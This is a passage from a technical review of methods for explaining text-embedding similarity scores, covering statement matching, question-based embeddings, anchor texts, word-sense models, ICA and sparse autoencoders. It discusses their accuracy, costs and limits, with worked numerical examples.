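Splitting also weakens the objection about context. If the encoder processes each statement separately, the rest of the text can't affect that statement's vector. But the encoder still mixes information between words within a statement, and the 0.9 is itself an unexplained cosine. The method replaces one unexplained score for the whole texts with several unexplained scores, each comparing statements that a person can read.

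In *Natural Language Decompositions of Implicit Content Enable Better Text Representations* (2023), Hoyle and colleagues had a language model write propositions that a reader could infer from a text, including ones the text never states. They then had people judge whether these propositions were plausible. The propositions helped in comparing arguments and in analysing opinions and legislators' behaviour. But with this method, two texts can match on a proposition that neither of them states. A social scientist studying public comments may want such matches, but they would be hard to defend in a comparison of contracts.

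*Description-Based Text Similarity* (Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) aims to let people search for sentences by describing them in general terms, such as "a company buys a competitor". A language model wrote accurate and misleading descriptions of sentences, and the researchers trained encoders to place each sentence near its accurate descriptions. The language model is used only before training, so searching doesn't require generating text. The description specifies how a result should be similar, but the score is a single number that doesn't show which part of the sentence matches the description.

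Writing statements for a million documents takes at least a million runs of a language model before the first search, though a search engine can store the results. Errors are a bigger problem, because if the model drops a "not" or adds a detail, the matching step uses the altered statement and the explanation still looks clear. Linking each statement to its source passage makes added content easier to spot, but dropped content is harder to notice because it leaves no statement to check. If the original search used an ordinary encoder, matched statements explain only the new procedure's score, not that encoder's.

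### Reasoning text before an embedding

Some recent encoders generate reasoning about an input, then compute an embedding from both. The reasoning reads like an explanation and, unlike a summary written afterwards, can influence the score.

*Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding queries with and without reasoning in UME-R1-7B, a model for searching text, images, videos and documents. Across 78 tasks, reasoning raised the average score from 61.7 to 64.5. It helped on 49 tasks, hurt on 28 and made no difference on one. Generating the reasoning text took an estimated 8.5 seconds per query.

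Fan and colleagues compared the correct result with the highest-scoring wrong result to see what the reasoning did. Reasoning brought the query closer to the correct result in 56.6% of cases. But in 15.7% of all cases, it brought the query closer to the correct result and even closer to a wrong one.

They then used integrated gradients to measure how much each generated word contributed to the two similarities. The reasoning received 64.5% of the attribution, so the model used it. But 66.2% of the five most influential generated words were the same for the correct result and the wrong one. For example, if a search for a kitten drinking milk also returns a picture of a kitten asleep beside a bowl, the word "kitten" in the reasoning supports both pictures equally. By a strict criterion, the reasoning distinguished the two results in only 6.1% of cases.

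Fan and colleagues checked this by replacing the influential shared words with padding. The correct result's lead grew by 0.0027 on average, a change that was tiny but distinguishable from zero. The word-level analysis covers only this model and mostly concerns images, videos and scanned documents, so the percentages may be quite different for an encoder that compares sentences.

One possible remedy is to have the model reason about the difference between the candidates. Fan and colleagues tried this on image classification tasks by adding, just before the embedding, text that contrasted the top two results. The added text corrected 14 mistakes and introduced 15 new ones.

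## Embeddings whose dimensions have stated meanings

Matching statements makes the parts of a comparison readable, but each match is still a cosine between two embeddings whose coordinates a person can't interpret. The coordinates become readable if each one is the answer to a fixed question about the text, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the questions are "Does the text mention an animal?", "Does it describe a medical treatment?" and "Does it name a day?". "A vet vaccinated the kitten on Monday" becomes (1, 1, 1), and "Someone vaccinated an animal" becomes (1, 1, 0). Their cosine is 2/√6, or about 0.82, because both texts mention an animal and describe a treatment, but only the first names a day.

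### Questions written and answered by a language model

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced embeddings of this kind under the name QA-Emb. One language model writes a list of yes/no questions, and another answers all of them for every text. Building the encoder only requires choosing the questions, so no weights are trained.

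Benara and colleagues designed QA-Emb for neuroscience. They wanted to predict the activity of each small region of a person's brain from the words the person had just heard, using brain scans of three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of podcasts. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, such as "Does the sentence include dialogue?", and predictions based on the answers had an average correlation of 0.116 with the recorded activity. This correlation was 26% higher than with an established interpretable method built on 985 word statistics, 5% higher than with BERT and 7% lower than with the best of several LLaMA language models. For one listener, a model with only 29 questions, short enough for a neuroscientist to read on a single page, gave better predictions than all 985 word statistics.

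QA-Emb did much worse at search. Benara and colleagues used 2,000 questions to match queries from MS MARCO with 5,210 documents, and learned a weight for each question. On a measure that is 1 when the right document always comes first, QA-Emb scored 0.45, compared with 0.37 for simple word counts and 0.77 for BM25, a standard keyword search formula. Combining BM25 with QA-Emb raised the score to 0.80, so the answers added some information that keywords lacked.

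### Questions that separate similar texts

Questions that a language model writes from a few examples are often too general. If almost every text gets a "yes", the question does little to distinguish them. In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) wanted questions that distinguish a group of texts from its closest neighbours. Their example is whales and dolphins. "Does it live in water?" also fits sharks, and "Is it a mammal?" also fits giraffes, but "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" separates whales and dolphins from both.

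The CQG-MBQA method starts with 6.8 million texts. An ordinary sentence encoder, UAE-Large-V1, computes their embeddings, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into 5,000 groups. For each group, GPT-4o-mini receives six texts from the group, 18 from the three nearest groups and 18 from elsewhere, and writes ten questions that should get a "yes" for the first six texts and a "no" for the others.

Language models don't always follow such instructions, so Sun and colleagues test every question on ten further texts, five from the group and five from outside it. The quality of a question is

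quality = (share of "yes" inside the group) − (share of "yes" outside it)

A question with four "yes" answers inside the group and one outside it scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The method keeps up to four of the best questions per group and drops any question that is too similar to one it has already kept. This left 9,614 questions.

Sun and colleagues estimated that having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about each of the 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO would cost $244,551, even with 20 questions in each prompt. They therefore had it answer each question for only about 1,000 texts, and used these answers to train one small neural network per question. Each network predicts the answer to its question from a text's UAE-Large-V1 embedding. This reduced the estimated cost to $41, of which $31 was for the training answers.

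### Reading a score

For vectors of zeros and ones, the dot product counts the questions that both texts answer with "yes". The squared length of each vector is the number of "yes" answers for that text. If one text has 40, the other has 90 and they share 30, then

cos = 30 / √(40 × 90) = 30 / √3600 = 0.5

Each question answered "yes" for both texts contributes exactly 1/60, and the 30 contributions add up to the score without a remainder or a reference input. The effect of changing an answer is also easy to calculate. If one of these 30 answers changed to "no" for the first text, the score would be 29/√(39 × 90), or about 0.49. Questions answered "no" for both texts have no effect, so two texts don't score as more similar just because neither is about sport.

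Much like Tversky's feature model, the formula raises the score for shared features and lowers it for unshared ones. It also has the problem Goodman pointed out, that the result depends on which features count. Suppose 20 of the 30 shared questions are different ways of asking whether a text is about health. If a single question replaced them, the texts would have 21 and 71 "yes" answers and share 11, and their cosine would fall from 0.5 to 0.28. The filter in CQG-MBQA removes near-duplicates, but it can leave many questions about the same subject.

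Sun and colleagues show part of an explanation of the similarity score for two medical study titles, one about cocoa and cognitive function and the other about dark chocolate and blood pressure. Both titles get a "yes" for "Is the content related to personal health or well-being?", which is a sensible reason to call them similar. Both also get a "yes" for "Is the method discussed in the article aligned with scientific standards?", which nobody could judge from a title. Each shared "yes" adds the same amount to the score.

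Sun and colleagues call the number of shared "yes" answers the "cognitive load" of an explanation, because a reader has to check that many questions. In the example it is 30. On STS data, CQG-MBQA had an average load of 449. Questions written in the style of QA-Emb, with the same kind of answer predictor, had a load of 1,467 and less accurate scores. A plain list of shared tokens had a load of 6, but its correlation with human ratings was 56.2, compared with 77.6 for CQG-MBQA.

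This measure equals the numerator of the cosine, so it tends to be highest for the most similar texts and is zero for texts that share nothing. It leaves out the 70 questions in the example that were answered "yes" for only one of the texts. A reader also needs those questions to understand why the score is only 0.5.

### A hierarchy of questions

Few readers will go through 449 questions to understand one score. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) shorten the list by arranging the questions in four levels. They divide the same kind of text collection into 40 groups, then split each group into five, and repeat the five-way split twice more. GPT-4o-mini writes questions that separate the groups at each level, so the questions become more specific as the groups get smaller. The four levels have 213, 861, 3,462 and 13,914 questions.

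A separate model then links each question to a more general one in the level above by turning both into statements and estimating how likely the specific statement is to imply the general one. In one example, a search query about low blood pressure and a matching passage share four "yes" answers at the fourth level. Two of the questions ask whether the text suits academic coursework and whether it aims to explain a concept. The explanation replaces them with "Is the article concerned with enhancing understanding or skills?". It replaces the other two with "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?", which reduces the number of questions in the explanation from four to two.

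The replacement doesn't affect accuracy, because the score still comes from the detailed questions, but it can make the explanation false. One question in the second pair was whether the information appears "in a clinical or educational context", which can be true of a text that doesn't discuss anatomy. Oda and colleagues report that for many pairs of levels, more than 67% of the specific questions implied their general replacement, according to the same model that had chosen the links. That could leave up to a third of the replacements without support. The shortened list can also include a general question when the two texts don't both have a "yes" for it.

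A user can also build the embedding from a higher level, which gives shorter explanations but less accurate scores. Oda and colleagues tested each level on seven STS datasets, seven clustering datasets and six search datasets. The clustering measure shows how well automatic groups match known categories, and the search measure rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. For all three measures, 100 is perfect:

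| Method | Questions | STS | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 213 | 66.94 | 26.27 | 6.39 |
| Level 2 | 861 | 74.28 | 32.61 | 16.71 |
| Level 3 | 3,462 | 78.77 | 36.93 | 27.29 |
| Level 4 | 13,914 | 79.27 | 38.04 | 31.62 |
| CQG-MBQA, rebuilt by Oda and colleagues | 16,419 | 79.28 | 38.16 | 30.93 |
| BM25 | – | – | – | 43.23 |
| UAE-Large-V1 | – | 85.93 | 42.11 | 56.19 |

Oda and colleagues recommend the third level as the best balance. This is reasonable for STS, where four times as many questions add only half a point. In search, the fourth level adds more than four points but still falls far behind both keyword search and the encoder that supplied its input. The gap is largest on SciFact, where a system has to find studies that bear on a scientific claim. The fourth level scored 25.40 there, against 68.70 for BM25 and 74.07 for UAE-Large-V1. This is probably because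 such searches depend on particular substances, genes or numbers, and no fixed list of questions can ask about all of them.

In their primer, Opitz and colleagues suggest that question-based embeddings lag behind because it is hard to find a set of questions that suits all texts. Encoders trained on measures of meaning graphs similarly depend on which measures are chosen.

The results also depend on the probability above which a small network's output counts as a "yes", which is 0.5 for the scores in the table. Accuracy peaked at a cut-off of about 0.3, but lower cut-offs make the lists longer, and Oda and colleagues warn that a very low one may produce "yes" answers that a person would reject. At a high cut-off of 0.7, a small set of general questions gave better STS scores than the same number of specific ones, because most specific questions got a "no" for almost every text.

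### Where the answers come from

In both CQG-MBQA and the hierarchical version, the answer predictors receive only the 1,024 numbers of the text's UAE-Large-V1 embedding, not the text itself. In the hierarchical version, each predictor reduces these to eight numbers and then to one probability. Nobody can read how the embedding led to the answers, even though the questions are readable. If the embeddings of "The treatment worked" and "The treatment did not work" are nearly the same, the predictors will probably give both texts the same answer to "Was the treatment successful?". The explanation could then wrongly list successful treatment as something the two texts have in common.

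Sun and colleagues compared the predicted answers with GPT-4o-mini's on texts kept out of training. The two agreed in 96% of cases, but always answering "no" would have given 88% agreement, because 88% of GPT-4o-mini's answers were "no". The predictors found 97% of GPT-4o-mini's "yes" answers, but only 74% of their own "yes" answers matched GPT-4o-mini's.

The lower figure matters more for explanations, because only "yes" answers appear in the list. A shared question is right only if both texts' "yes" answers are correct. If errors in the two texts were independent, that would be true of 0.74², or 55%, of shared questions, which is 16 or 17 of the 30 in the example. The true figure may be higher, since similar texts often share a property, but Sun and colleagues didn't measure it. Oda and colleagues trained each predictor on about 100 texts instead of 1,000 and report no answer accuracy.

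GPT-4o-mini's answers can be wrong too. Benara and colleagues tested several language models of the time on 54 sets of texts, each with known answers to a yes/no question. The models did well on average but were close to chance on "Is the input about math research?". The texts whose correct answer was "no" came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models answered "yes" for most of them. Benara and colleagues also trained a faster model to predict the answers to their 674 questions directly from the text. Its answers matched the originals in 88.5% of cases, and using them hardly changed the brain predictions, because each prediction combines many answers and single errors tend to average out. The same averaging helps a similarity score but not an explanation, because people read an explanation's answers one by one.

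A person or a program can check yes/no answers against the text, which is an advantage over most other explanations of similarity. Asking a language model the 30 shared questions about both texts takes 60 answers, far fewer than answering all 9,614 questions for every text in a collection. This check finds false answers, but it can't show whether a correct answer came from the right part of the text, since a predictor might answer "yes" to a question about blood pressure for any text about medicine.

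### Anchor texts instead of questions

Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, replace the questions with example texts, called anchors. Each coordinate is the cosine between the text and one anchor, computed with an ordinary encoder:

e(t) = [cos(a₁, t), cos(a₂, t), …, cos(aₙ, t)]

The anchors come from the same 6.8 million texts that Sun and colleagues used. The program picks texts whose embeddings are as far apart as possible, so the anchors cover many subjects. It doesn't need a language model to write or answer questions, and 200 to 500 anchors are enough.

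With 500 anchors and UAE-Large-V1 as the encoder, LDIR scored 82.82 on STS, only about three points below UAE-Large-V1 itself. It was 3.4 points behind in clustering (38.67) and 9.5 points behind in search (46.68), where it was still well ahead of the question-based embeddings. Much of this advantage seems to come from keeping exact values. When Wang and colleagues set the 25 highest values of each text to 1 and all others to 0, the STS score fell to 75.87, below that of CQG-MBQA. So question-based embeddings probably lose accuracy partly because reducing every property to "yes" or "no" discards information, and not only because the questions are poorly chosen.

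The drawback is that the coordinates mean much less. Wang and colleagues describe the titles of two papers, one on recognising names in text and one on antennas. The first title has a cosine of 0.76 with an anchor about name recognition and 0.36 with one about antennas. The antenna title has values of 0.39 and 0.66. The pattern makes sense, but every value is an unexplained cosine. All the values are positive, so the two titles have a cosine of 0.85 with each other on the four anchors that Wang and colleagues show, even though the papers are unrelated. A reader learns more from the pattern of high and low values than from this final score.

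The version with zeros and ones had a cognitive load of 14, compared with 449 for CQG-MBQA, but the two numbers aren't really comparable because a question states a property, while the reader has to guess which of an anchor's properties the text shares. Wang and colleagues accept that LDIR is less interpretable than using questions and treat the choice of a suitable measure as an open problem. They also tried to make the coordinates more specific by comparing texts and anchors with four encoders, trained separately on grammar, similarity, sentiment and inference. This version averaged 61.39 on three STS datasets, compared with 74.44 for CQG-MBQA.

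UAE-Large-V1 dates from 2023, so all these methods are probably further behind the strongest encoders of 2026 than the figures suggest.

### Questions from medical knowledge

General questions work poorly for specialised texts, because almost every clinical note gets a "yes" for "Is the text about health?". In *QIME*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) create questions for biomedical texts using an ontology, a structured catalogue of a field's concepts and the relations between them. They cluster the texts, identify the medical concepts that characterise each cluster, and have a language model write questions based on those concepts.

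Tang and colleagues tested QIME on similarity, clustering and search with biomedical texts. It was more accurate than earlier interpretable methods and substantially narrowed the gap with strong biomedical encoders, which were still more accurate.

QIME can also build its embeddings without training a predictor for each question, and Tang and colleagues found that this improved accuracy further. But better scores don't show that the individual answers are right, and a doctor who relies on an explanation needs those answers to be correct.

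### Mixtures of word senses

Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2025), in *iBERT*, build the readable parts into the encoder itself. Their model stores eight "sense vectors" for each token, which are the same in every sentence. A transformer reads the whole sentence and only decides how much weight each sense gets. The output at position i is

oᵢ = Σ α(ℓ, i, j) c(xⱼ, ℓ)

where c(xⱼ, ℓ) is sense ℓ of token j, α is its weight, and the sum runs over all tokens and senses. In the simplest version, the embedding is the average of these outputs.

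Once the weights are set, every remaining step is a sum, so the dot product of two embeddings divides exactly into contributions from pairs of senses, one from each sentence. Two sentences of four tokens have 32 senses each, which makes 1,024 pairs. The sense vectors for "kitten" don't depend on the words around it, unlike the contextual vectors in ColBERT. Context affects only the weights, but the transformer that sets them is as hard to interpret as any other.

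Anand and colleagues evaluated iBERT on writing style. On STEL, a test of how well embeddings capture differences in style, it scored 38.3%, compared with 31.6% for an ordinary BERT model they pretrained on the same data. In the same setting, iBERT did slightly worse at judging whether two texts had the same author (58.2 against 60.6). It had about 14% more parameters and ran about 2% slower. These results don't show how far iBERT is behind a strong sentence encoder on STS or in search.

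The senses also have no names when training ends, as is true of the features of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers have to find out afterwards what each sense responds to, such as emoji or sarcasm, whereas a question's meaning is known from the start.

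## Splitting an existing embedding into sparse features

iBERT requires training a new encoder, and question-based embeddings replace the encoder's dimensions with new ones. Neither explains the scores of a search engine that already stores ten million ordinary embeddings. For those, researchers look for directions that people can name and rewrite each embedding in terms of them. They can choose the axes freely, since rotating all embeddings leaves every cosine unchanged.

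### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes along which the values are as statistically independent of each other as possible. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, use it to divide a cosine among such axes. They subtract the average embedding from every embedding and then "whiten" the result, which gives every coordinate a variance of 1 and removes all correlations between coordinates. If Z holds the whitened embeddings as rows, ICA finds a rotation R that makes the columns of

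S = ZR

as independent as possible. After scaling each row to length one, the cosine of two embeddings is still a sum of products, with one term for each axis, but ICA tends to concentrate it in a few large terms. Yamagiwa and colleagues illustrate this with GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single vector of 300 numbers. "Ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485. On an axis that the researchers named "spectrum" after its highest-scoring words, the two words have values of 0.535 and 0.554, whose product of 0.296 makes up 61% of the cosine. The next largest terms are 0.030 for chemistry, 0.022 for function words and 0.014 for boxing, presumably because of weight classes such as light heavyweight. The remaining 296 axes together supply 0.123. Principal component analysis, which picks axes by variance, gives the same total without any large term.

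Yamagiwa and colleagues decided which axes to show by calculating how large a product would be by chance. For this pair, only the spectrum and chemistry axes passed their significance test, and together they account for about two-thirds of the cosine.

Whitening stretches some directions and shrinks others, so the cosine in this example differs from that of the original vectors, and ICA explains a modified measure of similarity. The researchers also had to name the axes by hand, and some had no clear meaning. They found more than 100 axes with matching meanings in GloVe and four language models, which suggests that the axes aren't artifacts of a single model. But they tested vectors for words and tokens, not embeddings of whole sentences.

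### How a sparse autoencoder works

ICA can't find more axes than the embedding has coordinates. According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks store more features than they have coordinates by using overlapping directions, which works because few features are present at once. *Position* (2025) likewise observes that a single sentence contains very few of the many concepts a whole collection may cover.

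A sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes use of this. Its encoder turns an embedding x into a much longer list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the embedding from that list:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, usually of length one, and c is the decoder's constant bias vector. Training adjusts all the parameters to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Older SAEs have no fixed k and instead penalize the feature strengths, which tends to make all of them too small.

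*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) trained SAEs on SimLM, a search encoder with 768-dimensional embeddings. The training data were the embeddings of 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from MS MARCO. The SAE had 24,576 features, and training took just under six hours on one consumer graphics card. Their version of TopK fixes only the average number of active features, so one passage can have more than another.

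The features initially have no names. To label each one, Park and colleagues collected the 30 passages that activated it most strongly and had GPT-4.1 mini summarise what they had in common in one to eight words. A passage about prices and wages in the 1960s activated features labelled "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" and "1960s-70s cultural and fashion evolution", among others. The features are much more coherent than SimLM's own coordinates. A language model asked to find the one passage out of ten that did not activate a feature succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 46% for single coordinates.

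### What a list of shared features leaves out

The usual explanation of a score lists the features that are active in both texts. To see how much of the score such a list covers, write each embedding as its reconstruction plus an error, a = â + ε_a and b = b̂ + ε_b. The dot product then has four terms:

a · b = â · b̂ + â · ε_b + ε_a · b̂ + ε_a · ε_b

Three of them involve an error, and no feature describes the errors. Leaving the bias aside, the term without an error is

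â · b̂ = Σᵢ zᵢ(a)zᵢ(b) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ zᵢ(a)zⱼ(b) (dᵢ · dⱼ)

Only the first sum comes from shared features. The second comes from pairs of different features whose directions are not at right angles. Some such pairs must exist because there are far more features than dimensions.

Suppose embeddings had four coordinates, with a = (0.7, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5) for "The kitten drinks milk" and b = (0.7, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5) for "A cat slurps something". Both have length one, and their cosine is 0.84. An SAE describes the first text as 0.7 of "cats" plus 0.5 of "dairy", and the second as 0.7 of "cats" plus 0.5 of "noisy eating". The directions of these features are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). The score then consists of:

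| Part of the score | Value |
|---|---|
| "Cats" in both texts | 0.49 |
| "Dairy" with "noisy eating" | 0.15 |
| First reconstruction with second error | −0.10 |
| First error with second reconstruction | 0.04 |
| Error with error | 0.26 |
| Total | 0.84 |

The list of shared features would contain only "cats", which supplies 58% of the score. The errors point in similar directions, so whatever the SAE missed in the two texts also makes them similar.

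Small overlaps between feature directions can add up to a large part of the similarity score. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 12,288 features on E5-large-v2 embeddings of 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. The average cosine between two feature directions was only 0.04, which they take as confirming that the features are independent. But with 32 active features in each text, there are 1,024 feature pairs. If two texts share eight features and all strengths are equal, the shared features contribute 8 units to the score. The other 1,016 pairs could contribute up to 1,016 × 0.04, or about 41 units, if their overlaps are typical and don't cancel out.

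The bias c leaves another gap in the explanation, because it adds c · c to every score, along with the products of c and each text's features. For embeddings of length one, the squared length of the average embedding equals the average cosine between random texts, which is 0.70 for E5-large. If training moved c close to the average embedding, c · c would add roughly 0.70 to every score, whichever texts were compared.

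### What reconstruction costs

A direct way to measure the loss is to run a search with the reconstructions instead of the original embeddings. Park and colleagues did this for SimLM on MS MARCO. They report MRR@10, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right passage, which counts as 0 if the passage is not in the top ten:

| Average active features | Variance lost | MRR@10 | Odd passage identified |
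|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimLM | – | 0.411 | – |
| 32 | 19.0% | 0.328 | 85.9% |
| 48 | 16.4% | 0.338 | 82.9% |
| 64 | 14.6% | 0.347 | 80.8% |
| 128 | 10.7% | 0.371 | 76.4% |

Using more features per text improves the reconstruction but makes individual features harder to interpret. Even with 32 features, the right passage was among the first 1,000 results for 96.4% of queries, compared with 98.6% for SimLM. The reconstruction still finds the right general group of passages but loses much of SimLM's ordering at the top, probably because the best candidates have similar scores and small errors can swap them. Two other encoders, TAS-B and GTR-T5, lost about as much quality or somewhat more. On a collection of COVID-19 papers that the SAE had not seen in training, SimLM's MRR@10 fell from 0.828 to 0.692 with 32 features and to 0.733 with 128.

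These losses are larger than one might expect from reconstruction figures alone. Shin and Kim's SAE explained 92.6% of the variance in E5's embeddings with 32 active features, which they describe as preserving the essential information. They did not measure how well the reconstructions retrieve documents.

Shin and Kim did test a practical use of the features. For a query about updated safety guidelines for operators of heavy machinery, they switched off a feature named "Industrial Safety". The original top result dropped to ninth place, and sentences about changes to rules moved up. They say this removes one concept without affecting the others, which would be true only if the feature's direction were at right angles to the rest. The new ranking also used a reconstructed query. If the original ranking did not, reconstruction error may explain part of the change.

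Squared error may be the wrong thing to minimise if the goal is to preserve cosines. *The Future is Sparse* (2025) describes CompressAE, an SAE for recommender systems that minimises the cosine distance between an embedding and its reconstruction. CompressAE also keeps negative strengths, which makes better use of its limited number of features. Negative strengths make explanations more awkward, though, because two texts with a strength of −0.5 for the same feature gain 0.25 in similarity from a concept that may be in neither text.

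### Scoring on the features themselves

Another option is to accept the change in scores and search with the features directly. Park and colleagues call this concept-level sparse retrieval (CL-SR). It treats features the way keyword search treats words:

s(q, d) = Σᵢ f_q(zᵢ(q)) × f_d(zᵢ(d)) × idf(i)

The sum covers features active in both the query q and the document d. The functions f_q and f_d, borrowed from BM25, limit the influence of very high strengths, and f_d also corrects for documents with many strong features. The weight idf(i) favours rare features, much as BERTScore's optional weight favours rare tokens. A feature found in half of all documents gets a weight of about 0.7, while one found in 1 of every 10,000 documents gets about 9.2.

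This score does not include errors, biases or pairs of different features, so the list of shared features explains it completely. CL-SR reached an MRR@10 of 0.368 with up to 65 features per passage, compared with 0.183 for BM25 and 0.411 for SimLM. The CL-SR result may be slightly too high, because Park and colleagues chose the settings of f_q and f_d on the same queries. CL-SR's index took up 1.27 GB, compared with 26 GB for SimLM's.

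CL-SR also did fairly well on the 988 queries for which BM25 did not find the right passage in its first 1,000 results, scoring 0.143 against 0.185 for SimLM. One query contained the word "womb", while the right passage contained "uterus". They matched on features such as "Uterine anatomy and health significance".

When CL-SR uses only the shared features, adding up the products of their raw strengths (the sum Σ zᵢ(a)zᵢ(b) from the expansion), its MRR@10 is 0.316. The full reconstructions from the same SAE reach 0.371. Part of this gap may come from limiting each passage to 65 features, but the rest must come from the bias and the interactions between different features. A list of shared features therefore misses information that SimLM uses to rank passages, even before accounting for reconstruction errors.

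Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *Latent Terms* that CL-SR performs substantially worse than the encoder it is built on, even though Park and colleagues trained and tested it on the same collection. *Latent Terms* instead applies an SAE to each token's vector before pooling. This SAE has 32,768 features, 16 of them active per token, and was trained on general web text. The method sums each feature's strengths over all tokens, takes the square root of the total and applies BM25.

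On the 15 datasets of the BEIR search benchmark, this raised the average score of the encoder Contriever from 0.415 to 0.474, and that of the stronger Nomic encoder from 0.521 to 0.526. It lowered the score of a ColBERT-style model from 0.547 to 0.500. Feature-based search therefore isn't necessarily worse than cosine similarity, but its success makes it less suitable for explaining the cosine. If Contriever's token vectors contain information that its cosine doesn't use, an explanation based on them can include information that didn't affect the original score.

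About a third of the features in *Latent Terms* respond to particular words, such as "bridge". Most of the others stand for broad topics, and only about a tenth stand for narrow concepts such as buying.

### Features from a different model

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for analysing large collections of text. The toolkit runs each text through a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses an existing SAE to extract features from the model's layer 50 at every token. It then keeps each feature's highest activation across the text, which gives a vector of 65,536 numbers. Despite the paper's title, this method does not split the embeddings of a sentence encoder.

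The toolkit compares datasets, finds features that tend to occur together, groups texts and searches for texts with a given property. To group texts, it marks each feature as present or absent and computes the Jaccard similarity between texts, which is the number of features two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. Two texts with 40 and 90 features, 30 of them shared, get 30/100 = 0.3. A user can also choose the respect in which texts are compared by restricting the features, for example to those whose names concern tone. In one comparison of chatbots, the features showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. Finding such differences with a language model alone cost two to eight times as much.

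These similarities are readable, but they describe what Llama registers in a text, not how a search engine's own encoder scored it.

*Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) trains an SAE for every layer of each search encoder it studies, then compares a query's features before and after query expansion, which adds related text to the query. The SAEs' reconstructions largely preserved the encoders' search behaviour.

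### Do different training runs find the same features?

An SAE's weights start as random numbers, and different starting values can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other and counted the two as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. By this measure, 42% of features were shared for the small language model Pythia 160M, and 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of features occurred in only one. TopK, the rule used in most of the work on embeddings, was less stable than the older penalty. Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so a good explanation doesn't show that a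 feature would reappear in another SAE.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. Most features recurred either almost always or almost never. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction, while many unstable ones responded to fragments of words or punctuation. The unstable features also filled much the same region of the space in every run, although each run divided it differently. A group of features could therefore add the same amount to a similarity score in two SAEs, while the contributions of individual features differ.

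Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and built new SAEs from those that recurred most often, with little loss in reconstruction. Finding the reliable features may not require training many SAEs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses statistics from a single run to predict which features are stable, and ranks a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. In the same study, 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time and 56% with 128, but almost none with 256. So increasing the number of active features improves reconstruction but may make the explanation depend more on chance.

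Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, question whether SAEs find a model's real features. They created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Reconstructions explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. On data from real language models, SAEs with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 on an automatic test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

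All four studies used artificial data or the internal vectors of language models, so the percentages may differ for sentence embeddings. Still, anyone who relies on an SAE to explain similarity scores can train a second one and check whether the same features appear in the explanation.

### Broad names and frequent features

Even a stable feature is of little use if its name also fits many others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that people had named by hand and found 235 different names. "Plural nouns" was the name of 101 features, and 82.1% of features shared a name with at least one other.

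Stricter labeling can remove some of these names. Shin and Kim let their language model mark a feature as unlabelable if its top sentences have no clear common thread, and Jiang and colleagues show theirs texts that do not activate the feature as well as texts that do. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a filter that gives low scores to "vague" umbrella labels. But a better name can't make a mixed feature consistent. One of Shin and Kim's features responds to a football club, a warship and a Greek hero, all called Ajax, so two sentences that share this feature may have only the name in common.

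Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, try to get more specific features instead. When they applied an ordinary SAE to E5-large, a question about Marx's theory of profit and a matching passage shared only two features, described as "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts". They therefore had a language model write a summary, a statement of purpose, and questions and answers for each training document, and trained small networks to predict the embeddings of these texts from the document's embedding. In their method, a feature counts as shared if it is active in the query and in either the document's embedding or one of the three predicted ones.

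The new explanation lists "Capitalist employment and wage labor", "Surplus value and capitalist profit" and "Prices, wages, and income distribution". It is much more informative, but the last two features are inactive in the SAE's description of the passage's actual embedding, which determines the score. Cai and colleagues respond by removing the directions of the shared features from the original embeddings. This lowered the cosine on all seven datasets, and the average drop was larger than when they removed the same number of the ordinary SAE's features. This is good evidence that the directions matter as a group, but not that each feature is named correctly.

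Vague features are often the most frequent. In the passage about the 1960s, the strongest feature by far was "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", with a strength of 4.94, while "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" had a strength of 0.90. Park and colleagues multiply each strength by the feature's idf weight, which lowers the first to 0.00 and raises the second to 5.80. In their study, the people who predicted SimLM's rankings from lists of features saw these adjusted values.

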